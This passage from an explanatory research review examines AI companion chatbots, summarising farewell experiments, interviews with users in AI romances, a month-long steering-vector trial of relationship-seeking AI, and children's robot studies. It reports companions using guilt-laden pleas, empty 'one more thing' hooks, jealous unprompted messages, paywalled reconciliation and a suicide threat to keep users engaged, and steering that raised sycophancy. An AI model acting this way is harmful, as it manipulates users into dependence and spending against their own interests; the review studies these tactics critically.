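Politeness may have mattered as much as curiosity or anger, but the questionnaire didn't measure it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied after the manipulative message. About 43 per cent responded politely, 31 per cent continued out of curiosity and 15 per cent reacted negatively. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Among those who received the plea "I need you", more than half were polite, and one reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". Heyselaar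 found no politeness effect with desktop computers, but many of these participants were polite to a program the researchers had introduced as an AI.

Others were less polite. One person asked the arm-grabbing companion whether it was threatening them, and another told the needy companion that it was about to stop existing.

The feelings people reported are weaker evidence than their behaviour. People were randomly assigned a reply, but not a level of curiosity or anger, and they described those feelings only after the conversation had ended. Someone who had just spent two minutes finding out what the "one more thing" was might have inferred that they had been curious.

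### Timing and content

All five tactics came at the same point in the conversation, so the differences in their effects reflect their content. "I need you" is the plainest claim of personhood in the table, and it produced the least extra conversation. Hinting at one more thing produced nearly four times as many messages without claiming any need. A companion therefore doesn't have to seem needy to delay someone's departure, at least with strangers.

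The comparison is rough because it used only one message for each tactic. People also had to reply to the hint to hear the rest, whereas the plea was complete. Some of the hint's advantage may therefore come from people's habit of asking "what is it?" when someone starts to tell them something.

Real apps also mix the two kinds of content. In one reply from the audit, the companion said it had taken a selfie that day and asked if the user wanted to see it. This hints that the user would miss something by leaving, but it also implies that the companion has a body and a daily life. Even "I want to say one more thing" attributes a wish to the chatbot, though a much weaker one than a plea not to leave does.

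The experiment can't show how much of the effect required emotional pressure, because the control reply accepted the goodbye and the other five all resisted it in some way. A friendly question about the person's plans for the evening might also have kept them for a message or two, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. It is also less informative about timing, because it didn't test the same appeals in the middle of a conversation, where they might have worked just as well or gone unnoticed.

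A chatbot that replies to a goodbye isn't acting entirely on its own initiative, because chatbots normally answer messages. But the user didn't ask it to try to reopen the conversation.

### The cost to the company

Restraint, neglect and pressure all made people more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it, but the hint did neither. A company that cared only about keeping users would therefore have good reason to prefer the hint. However, people rated an imaginary app after only reading about the exchange, so their ratings can't show how many real users would leave.

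In Karpas's interview, De Freitas says people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app uses the fear of missing out, though his team's participants rated all five tactics, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the control reply. They seem to have noticed the hint to some extent and not minded it much.

Noticing manipulation may offer some protection. De Freitas (2026) reports in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity. But such protection can be limited. In the ebook experiment, most people chose a promoted book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

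Whether the hint is manipulative depends partly on whether there was already something more to say. A friend who says "one more thing" at the door usually has something in mind. In this experiment, the researchers took the hint from a real app's reply, and their own chatbot had to generate the "one more thing" after the participant replied. Using an empty promise to keep someone who has said they want to go comes close to exploiting their judgment, even if they stay only a minute or two longer.

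But staying a minute or two longer is not the same as dependence, and none of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day, found it harder to stop, or slept less. An app that delays every goodbye might build a habit over several months, or it might irritate people into leaving for good.

### Companions that ask for care

Interviews with people in longer relationships suggest what the experiments could have missed. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. The relationships had lasted from about a month to two years. Thirteen participants also shared chat excerpts, so the researchers could read some of what the companions had written.

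The companions often sought care from their users. When one man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion accused its user of being interested in the male student sitting next to her in a scene they were role-playing, and she had to defend herself repeatedly.

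The companions also kept asking questions. One man felt better after telling his companion about a bad mood. That would have been a natural place to stop, but the companion asked him to describe the improvement in more detail. A woman said that whatever she told her companion, it "had something else to ask".

Sometimes the pressure led to spending. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay to continue making up.

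In the most extreme case, a companion threatened to kill itself if the woman using it left. A user had based the companion on a mentally ill character in a novel, so the threat may have come from the companion's description. The threat frightened the woman, who ended the relationship and was afraid to start another one with an AI.

These accounts may explain why "I need you" had so little effect in the experiment. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect on strangers, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are already close to. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt obliged to look after their companions. A claim of need may become more effective as a relationship develops, while a hint works from the start. Neither study tested this. People who already felt responsible for a companion may also have been more willing to talk about it.

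Chen and Hiniker call these designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues had set out seven such patterns earlier in 2026 in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*. These include asking for care, starting arguments and cutting users off from other people. They drew on the romance interviews, their own test conversations with Character.ai personas, and the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. When one user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, the companion replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

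A companion app can try to stop users leaving without using a chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a University of British Columbia study of Reddit posts, quotes the message that Character.AI displayed to people deleting their accounts. It warned that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". Everyone got the same message, but it claimed a relationship with the user and threatened them with a loss as they were leaving.

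The definition is useful for naming a problem but hard to apply, because it depends on whose interests a design serves, and chat logs don't show why a company built a chatbot to write as it does. Hiniker and colleagues also count it as coaxing when ChatGPT or Claude ends an answer by offering more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. Some users will find that offer tiresome, and others will want the recipes. The category also combines several features, including claims of personhood, such as asking for care, and initiative, such as asking unprompted questions. We can therefore infer little about the other patterns from evidence that one harms people.

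Sixteen people can't show how common these experiences are. They used more than a dozen different products, some had already written publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. They also described companions that sometimes behaved well. One woman's companion encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it also told her she would always have it.

### Messages nobody asked for

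An unprompted message from a companion app is a clearer case of initiative than a reply to a goodbye. There is very little evidence about such messages, and it consists mainly of a few people's descriptions. Neither the farewell experiments nor the interviews compared users who received unprompted messages with similar users who didn't.

A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had both a boyfriend and an AI companion. When she travelled to her boyfriend's city, the companion sent her notifications asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of with it. Another read, "I could be better." She disliked the jealousy, and had started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" when talking to the companion because it reacted a little better to that. Its reactions had changed what she was willing to tell it, but they hadn't kept her from visiting him.

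Those notifications combined at least three features: the app sent them unasked, they used information about her boyfriend, and they expressed jealousy. A plain reminder to open the app, sent at the same time, would have lacked the memory and the claim of personhood, and might have been much easier to ignore.

But people can also read feelings into the timing of messages alone. Another participant's companion sent her occasional messages. She realised this might be the platform nudging her to chat, but also thought that a companion might fear being ignored and feel alive only while talking to its user. People easily take an alert as a sign of need when it comes from something that seems to have needs, as with the Tamagotchi's beeps.

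Shen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that notifications, among other design elements, might encourage addictive chatbot use, but they cite no measurement of the effect. The experiment with activity monitors randomised the wording of unprompted emails, but everyone who stopped uploading data got one, so it couldn't show what effect sending an email had. The emails also came from a company rather than from a character who claimed to miss the user. Lawmakers who restrict unprompted questions from companions are therefore acting on a plausible concern, with little direct evidence of how much such questions contribute to dependence.

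Some dependence on chatbots doesn't require notifications. One person quoted by Shen and colleagues kept deleting a chatbot app and downloading it again. A deleted app can't send notifications, so something else must have brought this person back.

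## A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI

A companion that sends no notifications can still behave like a friend once its user opens the app. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how such behaviour affects people. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last day.

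The trial randomised how strongly each participant's chatbot sought a relationship, whether their conversations were about the participant's own life or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Relationship-seeking combined humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

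### How a steering vector sets the dose

Written instructions are a crude way to vary warmth. A model told to be "quite warm" may write much the same as one told to be "very warm", and a user can simply ask it to drop the act. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta. The model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the first:

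h′ = h + λv

The model's own activity at one layer is h, the steering vector is v, and λ is a multiplier. The later layers work from h′ = h + λv instead of h. If h and v had only two numbers each, with h = (3, 1) and v = (0.4, −0.2), then λ = 0.5 would give (3.2, 0.9), λ = 1 would give (3.4, 0.8) and λ = −1 would give (2.6, 1.2). Changing λ changes only the size and sign of the shift, which always lies along the same line.

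To find v, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Training left the chatbot itself untouched and adjusted only v, to minimise

loss = −log σ(dβ × [change in log-probability of the warm reply − change in log-probability of the cold reply])

where d is 1 when the vector is added and −1 when it is subtracted, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when adding v makes warm replies likelier and cold ones less likely, and when subtracting v does the opposite.

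Doubling λ doubles the shift inside the model, but people might not notice twice the warmth, so the team tested the vector on 297 other people. Their ratings of the chatbot's relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, and its replies stayed coherent. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models given only a written instruction dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

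The main trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with about 400 people on each. Most of the results compare the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1). The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for comparison. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already on the warm side.

### What a month of warmth changed

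All the outcomes in the table use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference (+0.2) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
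| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI assistants are conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |

Warmth made the chatbot more attractive without making it seem more useful. It also increased attachment, which the team measured mainly by sadness at the end of each week. The increase in people's plans to seek AI companionship is closer to a sign of future dependence, but plans are easy to state, and the researchers did not check whether anyone carried them out.

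The trial did not detect any difference in emotional or social health between people who used warm and cold versions. Participants answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month.

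People who talked about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and 7.5 points higher on plans to seek AI companionship than people who debated policy. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this gap comes from the questions, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who spent the month debating policy had less reason to do either.

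Emotional conversations also left people with slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check for harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who had debated policy for a month ended about 0.09 standard deviations better off than the single-conversation group, and those who had talked about their feelings ended about the same. (The published interval for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) On this evidence, emotional conversations didn't harm people but may have replaced something that would have helped them slightly. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

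On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. The pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took time and earned them nothing, but 44 per cent still did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to do it, but halving odds of 44 to 56 gives a share of about 28 per cent, so people were roughly one and a half times as likely.

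People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones overall, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest one. Of those who did, 15.8 per cent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Some may have hoped for a kinder farewell.

### The peak at moderate doses

Engagement, attachment, friendliness and plans for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the full dose put people off somewhat. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", in which robots that look almost human disturb people, and suggest that excessive emotion or claims of lived experience may provoke a similar aversion. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the drop, since the replies remained coherent at the full dose.

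A larger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, but more warmth does not always make people more attached. This makes risky products harder to spot by how effusive they are. A company that trains its chatbot on users' reactions, as Chai did, would have no reason to make it extremely warm, because users prefer something milder. Training would tend to settle near the level of warmth that attaches people most.

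Typical 2025 models were near that dose, and the trend had been upwards for two years. But the trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be well above or below 0.5. The figure for commercial models also comes from a language model's scores for single replies, which may not reflect how warm those models become over a long conversation.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers separate how much someone likes an experience from how much they want to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues argue that something similar, though much milder, happened to people who used the warm chatbots.

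In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with warmer versions. Feelings of connection and being understood fell in every group, and fell fastest with the warmer versions, so it is hard to interpret the growing sadness as the normal deepening of a good relationship.

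Liking for the warm versions fell only modestly, though. Engagement with them fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while engagement with the cold versions rose by slightly more. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from increased engagement with the cold versions, and engagement with the warm ones was still higher at the end.

The evidence for growing want also depends heavily on the last week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks this referred to a weekend without the chatbot, but in the fourth it meant that the conversations were over for good. Most of the rise came in that final week. People are naturally sadder about a permanent parting, and some may have been sorry to lose an easy job that paid £12 an hour. Neither point explains why the sadness grew more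 with warm versions, because everyone faced the same ending and earned the same wage. But both make it doubtful that the sadness would have kept rising at that rate in a fifth or sixth week.

Sadness at parting is a rough measure of how much people want to keep using a chatbot. Participants couldn't open the chatbot at midnight or stay for three hours, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would use it more than they meant to. Trials of the robot seal PARO had the same limitation.

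### How an odds ratio becomes one person in 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell, because an average can hide people for whom the two moved in opposite directions.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In this trial, a "dependency profile" means falling liking combined with rising sadness. It was more common with warm versions than cold ones (odds ratio 1.28).

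To turn that ratio into a number of people, suppose that 21 per cent of people with a cold chatbot have the profile, which fits the published results. Their odds of having it are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 for people with a warm chatbot, or a share of 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4 per cent. The difference is 4.4 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.044 gives what epidemiologists call the number needed to harm, about 23. For every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more has the profile.

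Emotional conversations had almost the same effect as warmth, again one extra person in 23. For people who had both, compared with people who had neither, the odds ratio rose to 1.70 and the number needed to harm fell to 11. The combined effect matters because real companion apps usually provide both.

The effects of the two ingredients add up, and the figures don't show them making each other worse. One in 23 is about 4.3 percentage points, and twice that is 8.7 points, or one in 11.5. In the invented experiment with talking bears, by contrast, nearly all the harm came from combining memory and initiative.

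The profile is also a weaker sign of dependence than its name suggests. It is based on the direction of each trend, not its size, so it would include a woman whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while her liking fell by one point. Ratings for warm versions started higher and had further to fall, which could make the profile more common among their users even if warmth had no effect on wanting. The tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase. The result for warmth alone had a p-value of 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The evidence for the combination is much stronger (p = 0.002).

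### Memory and the illusion of personalisation

Half of the participants had a chatbot with a memory. GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation, including facts about the person, their preferences and feelings, the advice they had received and anything the chatbot had said about itself. It then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. From the second day, the chatbot received these notes with an instruction to use them. For the other participants, the chatbot started each conversation afresh.

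People noticed when their chatbot had memory. They rated how much it seemed to remember their earlier conversations at 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 among people whose chatbot had no memory. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health, and Kirk and colleagues describe its effects overall as mostly null. There were two small exceptions. Memory moved people 3.0 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and increased their impression that AI assistants are conscious by 4.5 points. Warmth shifted these ratings about five times and two and a half times as much, respectively.

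Memory had little effect in this trial, at least on average across warm and cold versions of the chatbot. This fits DeepMind's five-day trial, in which memory hardly changed how close people felt to a chatbot. The longer trial also answers two objections to DeepMind's, because its chatbot had up to twenty conversations to draw on instead of four and many participants had a version with some personality. But no chatbot lost its memory of a participant, so the distress that companion users report when an app forgets them could still be real.

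Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth can make a chatbot seem to remember its users even when it doesn't. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated its memory 13.2 points higher than the others did. The researchers call this an illusion of personalisation. For example, a warm reply might praise someone for thinking so carefully about their family. That would suit almost anyone who has just mentioned a sister, but it sounds like something an old acquaintance would say.

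The illusion probably doesn't explain why real memory made so little difference. Real memory raised the score by about 50 points, nearly four times as much as the illusion did, which left plenty of room for a separate effect. A simpler explanation is that people can tell when a chatbot remembers them and don't care very much. The illusion is more worrying for privacy, because people cannot judge from the feel of a conversation what an app has stored about them. A company could seem to know its users without keeping any records.

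### Which part of the bundle did the work?

The trial is strong evidence that relationship-seeking increases attachment, but relationship-seeking includes joking and asking how someone's interview went, as well as claims of personhood, such as a chatbot saying it grew up by the sea. One vector increased all of these together, so the results cannot show whether the claims of lived experience added anything to the jokes and the kindness.

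The vector also changed how readily the model agreed with people. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, a wider range of doses than the trial used. Since Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable advice makes people trust a chatbot more and want to use it again, some of the attachment may have been a response to flattery. The cold versions were also colder than the unaltered model, so the gap between warm and cold overstates what someone would gain or lose by moving from a normal assistant to a warm one.

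An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of claiming a human life. For *Engagement vs. Deceit*, Bickmore, Schulman and Yin (2009) built an animated exercise counsellor that talked with people every day and told them stories. It presented the stories to some participants as its own history and to others as things that had happened to people it knew. The counsellor's advice and general manner were the same in both groups.

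Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues (2016) found in *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* that participants who heard first-person stories were more likely to talk to the virtual counsellor and enjoyed its stories more. They didn't look forward to the conversations significantly more, and they were no more likely to call the counsellor dishonest. So a claim of personhood can increase use by itself. This is only a finding about engagement, and a few more conversations may have been good for people in a programme meant to get them walking. The finding about dishonesty could mean that people treated the stories as harmless fiction, or that some of them never thought to question a biography that was entirely made up.

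Nasihati Gilani and colleagues then varied what kind of being told the stories. Sixty people each talked with two male characters, one who told stories about himself and one who told stories about an acquaintance. A third of the participants talked with real men on video, a third with animated figures who had human life stories, and a third with animated figures who openly described themselves as computer-generated. When asked about meeting a celebrity, the first-person character with a human history recalled queuing for a football player's autograph. The computer-generated version said he had talked to the same player and kept the conversation logs because he had no way to get an autograph.

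On the main measure of rapport, the first-person character did better only when he had a human history, so saying "I" was apparently not enough. Other results fit this pattern less well. People reported sharing more personal information with the first-person character (3.92 against 3.65 on a five-point scale) and found him more trustworthy, with no clear sign that a human history was necessary for either. How long they talked did not depend on who the stories were about. With 20 people in each group, one session and dozens of measures, the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers also mention a robot exercise coach that got similar ratings whether it claimed to come from another planet or described itself as a robot.

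People also invite this kind of talk. In a museum study that Nasihati Gilani and colleagues cite, visitors treated a virtual soldier as a person in almost 97 per cent of their questions and asked about the technology in 3 per cent. A designer who removes every claim of a human life must still decide what the chatbot should say when someone asks where it grew up.

### Two trials that found no average effect

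In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, neither voice nor topic significantly affected how participants fared, although participants and the chatbot behaved differently across conditions. The effects had looked stronger in an earlier version of the paper. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), written after that version came out, reported that voice reduced loneliness and dependence compared with text at low and moderate use, but that this advantage shrank at high use. This claim no longer appears in the revised abstract.

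The link between heavy use and worse outcomes still held after the revision, though Fang told AI Frontiers that loneliness might be causing the use instead of resulting from it. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive were more dependent on it.

Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance, while Fang and colleagues found no effect of topic on dependence. These results may not conflict, because the trials used different measures, and a wish to discuss problems with a chatbot falls well short of emotional dependence or problematic use. Fang and colleagues also divided 981 people among nine combinations of voice and topic, about 109 in each, while Kirk and colleagues could compare roughly 1,000 people on each topic. In addition, giving a chatbot an expressive voice is a much narrower change than giving it a relationship-seeking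 character. The two trials broadly agree that a month of short conversations has little effect on well-being on average.

Neither trial compared chatting with a different activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Replika has most of the features that might matter and the games have almost none, so a difference would have been easy to notice but impossible to attribute to any one feature. The groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships, though a modest effect could have gone undetected in a sample this small.

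Guingrich and Graziano found more when they looked at individuals. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. Participants rated the effect from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful), and the researchers measured its size as the distance from the neutral point of 4, so a man who gave a 6 because he thought Replika had improved his marriage would count the same as one who gave a 2 because he thought it had damaged his.

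The researchers propose that wanting company leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, and that seeing a mind in it increases its effect on their other relationships. This order is plausible, but the researchers didn't control who saw a mind in Replika. People who felt that the chats had changed their lives might have started to see it as more than software as a result.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that people supply much of a chatbot's character themselves. In the study, 110 existing companion users talked once a week to a generic chatbot with no special design. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge. Like the children who gave their toys a mental life, these users may have given the chatbot a character that its design lacked. The study had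 no comparison group of people new to companions, so it can't show how much of the change came from the users' earlier relationships and how much from getting used to the chatbot.

### Reminders that the system is not human

Platforms could counter a chatbot's claims of personhood by reminding users that they are talking to an AI. AI Frontiers describes a California bill, proposed in 2025, that would have required chatbot platforms to do this periodically. None of the trials in this section tested such reminders, so the evidence on how well they work for adults is indirect, and most of it is discouraging.

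A reminder corrects a false belief, but people don't seem to need a false belief to become attached. Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants did not think AI is conscious, and on average they saw their chatbot more as a tool than a friend. The warm versions still left them sadder at parting. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, advice was likewise about as persuasive when people knew it came from an AI.

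The artificial characters in Nasihati Gilani and colleagues' study repeatedly mentioned in their stories that they were computer-generated, in effect giving people a constant reminder. People felt no less rapport with them overall than with the characters who had human histories, but telling stories in the first person added rapport only for the characters with human histories. If that result holds up in larger studies, it would favour designing a character that never claims a human life over letting it claim one and occasionally interrupting with a correction.

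Reminders that a chatbot is software might do more for people whose beliefs have begun to shift. A month with a warm chatbot increased belief in AI consciousness by 4.9 points, while a single conversation had no detectable effect, so there is a gradual change that reminders could counter. Guingrich and Graziano's results give a further reason to try reminders, if chatbots affect people's relationships because people see a mind in them. But if a desire for company causes people both to see a mind in the chatbot and to be affected by it, telling a lonely man that his companion is software will leave him just as lonely, and a reminder that arrives while he is describing a bereavement could make him feel worse.

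## Children's robots and AI toys

Several companies now sell soft toys with chatbots inside, so the teddy bear with five additions is a real product. Researchers have mostly studied the additions one or two at a time, using robots in schools and museums, often a small humanoid called Nao. The table shows how six changes affected closeness, usually measured with statements such as "Nao feels like a friend to me", and trust, measured with statements such as "I feel that Nao can keep one of my secrets".

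| What the researchers changed | Children | Closeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult said that the robot lacked human thoughts and feelings | 144, aged 8 to 9 | No clear difference | Lower |
| The robot said so itself | 276, aged 8 to 10 | Lower | Lower |
| Children learned that a person was controlling the robot | 168, aged 7 to 10 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The robot confided its weaknesses | 293, aged 7 to 10 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
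| The robot asked questions | The same 293 | No clear difference | Higher |
| The robot remembered the child | 44, nearly all aged 8 to 10 | Higher by the fifth session | Not measured |

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

The evidence on reminding adults that a chatbot is not human is mostly indirect, but researchers have tested such reminders directly on children. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had each child spend about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sitting beside them interrupted 14 times. After the story, for example, she told half of the children that fairytales often feature dragons and wizards, and the other half that the story had come from Nao's computer, because robots can only say what is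 in their computer. Over the session, she told this second group that Nao lacks intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, an identity and an understanding of other people. Nao said the same things to both groups.

With the reminders, children rated Nao as much less alive on average (1.79 against 2.95 on a five-point scale). They also trusted it less (3.89 against 4.33), but closeness hardly differed (3.75 against 3.89). Some children apparently stopped believing that the robot had feelings but still regarded it as a friend, much as adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to a chatbot they didn't think was conscious.

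However, the margin of error allows for a real drop in closeness of up to about 0.4 points, and a larger experiment did find a drop. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than children who didn't hear this, apparently because they found it less humanlike. Van Straten and colleagues had avoided this design in 2020, partly because a robot that describes its own limits might seem self-aware, but that worry now looks less serious. The results may differ because children responded differently when the message came from the robot, or because the second experiment had nearly twice as many children.

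Explaining how a robot works seems to have less effect. In another experiment, van Straten and colleagues showed some children that a person was operating Nao. These children thought it less autonomous and less humanlike, but felt as close to it and trusted it as much as the other children did. Children in earlier studies also credited a robot with free will after watching someone program it. Designers who want a toy to correct a child's impression may therefore do better to have it mention what it can't feel than explain its microphone.

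### Confidences, questions and requests for help

In the 2020 experiment, Nao never claimed to have feelings, so the reminders corrected a belief the children had formed themselves. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a robot's own words by varying two features in a factorial design at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child spent three or four minutes asking Nao eight questions from a sheet.

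Nao gave half of the children factual answers, for example that newer robots would come along in time. It told the other half about its mechanical weaknesses, for example that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and often added that it didn't usually talk about this. Independently of this split, Nao also asked half of the children four questions, such as how old they were.

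Neither feature affected closeness, and there was no interaction between them. Questions increased trust from 3.85 to 4.09 and made children more likely to think that Nao understood their thoughts. The confidences slightly reduced children's belief that Nao understood their feelings, though the researchers had expected them to increase it. Some children didn't believe they were hearing a secret, pointing out that many others were taking part in the same experiment, or that a robot can't decide for itself what to tell people.

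This experiment is a mild test of claims of personhood. Nao's weaknesses were real and mechanical, and the robot stood completely still without blinking. A toy that says it gets lonely makes a different kind of claim, and keeps making it at home for months. The versions with questions also lasted longer, so the effect of the questions is hard to separate from the effect of more conversation.

A robot may influence a child more by asking for something than by confiding. *Can You Help Me* (2026) reports that children trusted a robot more when it asked them for help. They also felt closer to it when it made an emotional request than when it only disclosed the emotion. Adults who felt obliged to look after their AI companions described something similar, though they had known their companions for much longer.

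### A robot that remembers

A chatbot's memory had little effect on how close adults felt to it in the trials by Akbulut, Kirk and their colleagues, but memory may matter more to schoolchildren. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) had 46 Dutch children talk to a robot called Hero five times over two months, for about 15 minutes each time. Hero asked each child to help it prepare for the Robot Olympics and, in between, chatted about things like animals and food.

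From the second session, Hero used its memory with about half of the children. It greeted them by name and with a secret handshake they had helped invent, mentioned things they had told it, picked topics they liked and kept to the choices they had made in the story. With the other children, it waved, made general remarks of the same length and did not keep their story choices from one session to the next.

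Closeness was about the same in both groups after the first and third sessions. By the fifth, it had fallen by more than half a point in both, but it was higher with memory (3.95 out of 5) than without (3.41). Memory therefore slowed the decline but did not deepen the friendship. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children may have first rated the friendship they hoped for and later the one they had.

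The children who met the forgetful Hero also became less keen to see it again, while the other group's interest held steady. A child who tells the robot her favourite animal and hears about a different one the next week has some reason to lose interest. Part of the gap may therefore exist because forgetting put children off, which would fit the distress adults feel when their companions forget them.

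Memory alone may not explain the study's results, because Hero also personalised its conversation. On average, 44 per cent of children smiled at the secret handshake and 14 per cent at the ordinary wave, but a handshake that two friends have made up is more fun than a wave even the first time. The groups were small, and two children dropped out of the no-memory group. Memory didn't make children say more about themselves, but Hero mostly asked about things few children would consider private, such as why they liked their favourite pizza topping.

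*Back to School* describes 113 children who practised maths with a robot over four sessions, with a nine-month break before the last one. A robot that personalised its conversation sustained the relationship better than one that didn't. To get reacquainted after the break, the personalised robot summarised a few things it had stored about the child. Being remembered was an important part of the effect, but only if the child noticed the references.

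These results may not apply to the youngest owners of talking toys. Ligthart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children aged 7 to 10 responded more warmly to a robot with a memory, but those aged 4 to 6 responded more warmly to one without.

### Adapting to the game or to the child

A robot can adapt in several ways. In 2017, Ahmad, Mubin and Orlando reported on three groups of children who played snakes and ladders with the robot Nao. The robot adapted to the game for one group, to the child's emotions for another, and to what it remembered for the third. Adapting to emotions was best at keeping children engaged, followed by adapting from memory. Adapting to the game didn't sustain their engagement.

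This ranking is uncertain because *Effect of different adaptations by a robot on children's long-term engagement*, an exploratory study that used the same game and the same three kinds of adaptation, found no significant difference between them. In both studies every group had an adaptive robot, so neither could show whether adapting was better than not adapting.

Another experiment by Ahmad's team did make that comparison, with children aged 10 to 12 who were learning words over two weeks. In *The Effects of Feedback on Children's Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, engagement stayed fairly high with a robot that adapted to the child's emotional state and fell with one that didn't. Children also learned more from the adaptive robot. But that robot also claimed feelings of its own, telling children who looked happy that it was happy too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the robot's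 responsiveness or its claimed feelings held the children's attention, and none of Ahmad's results concern closeness.

### What talking toys told their testers

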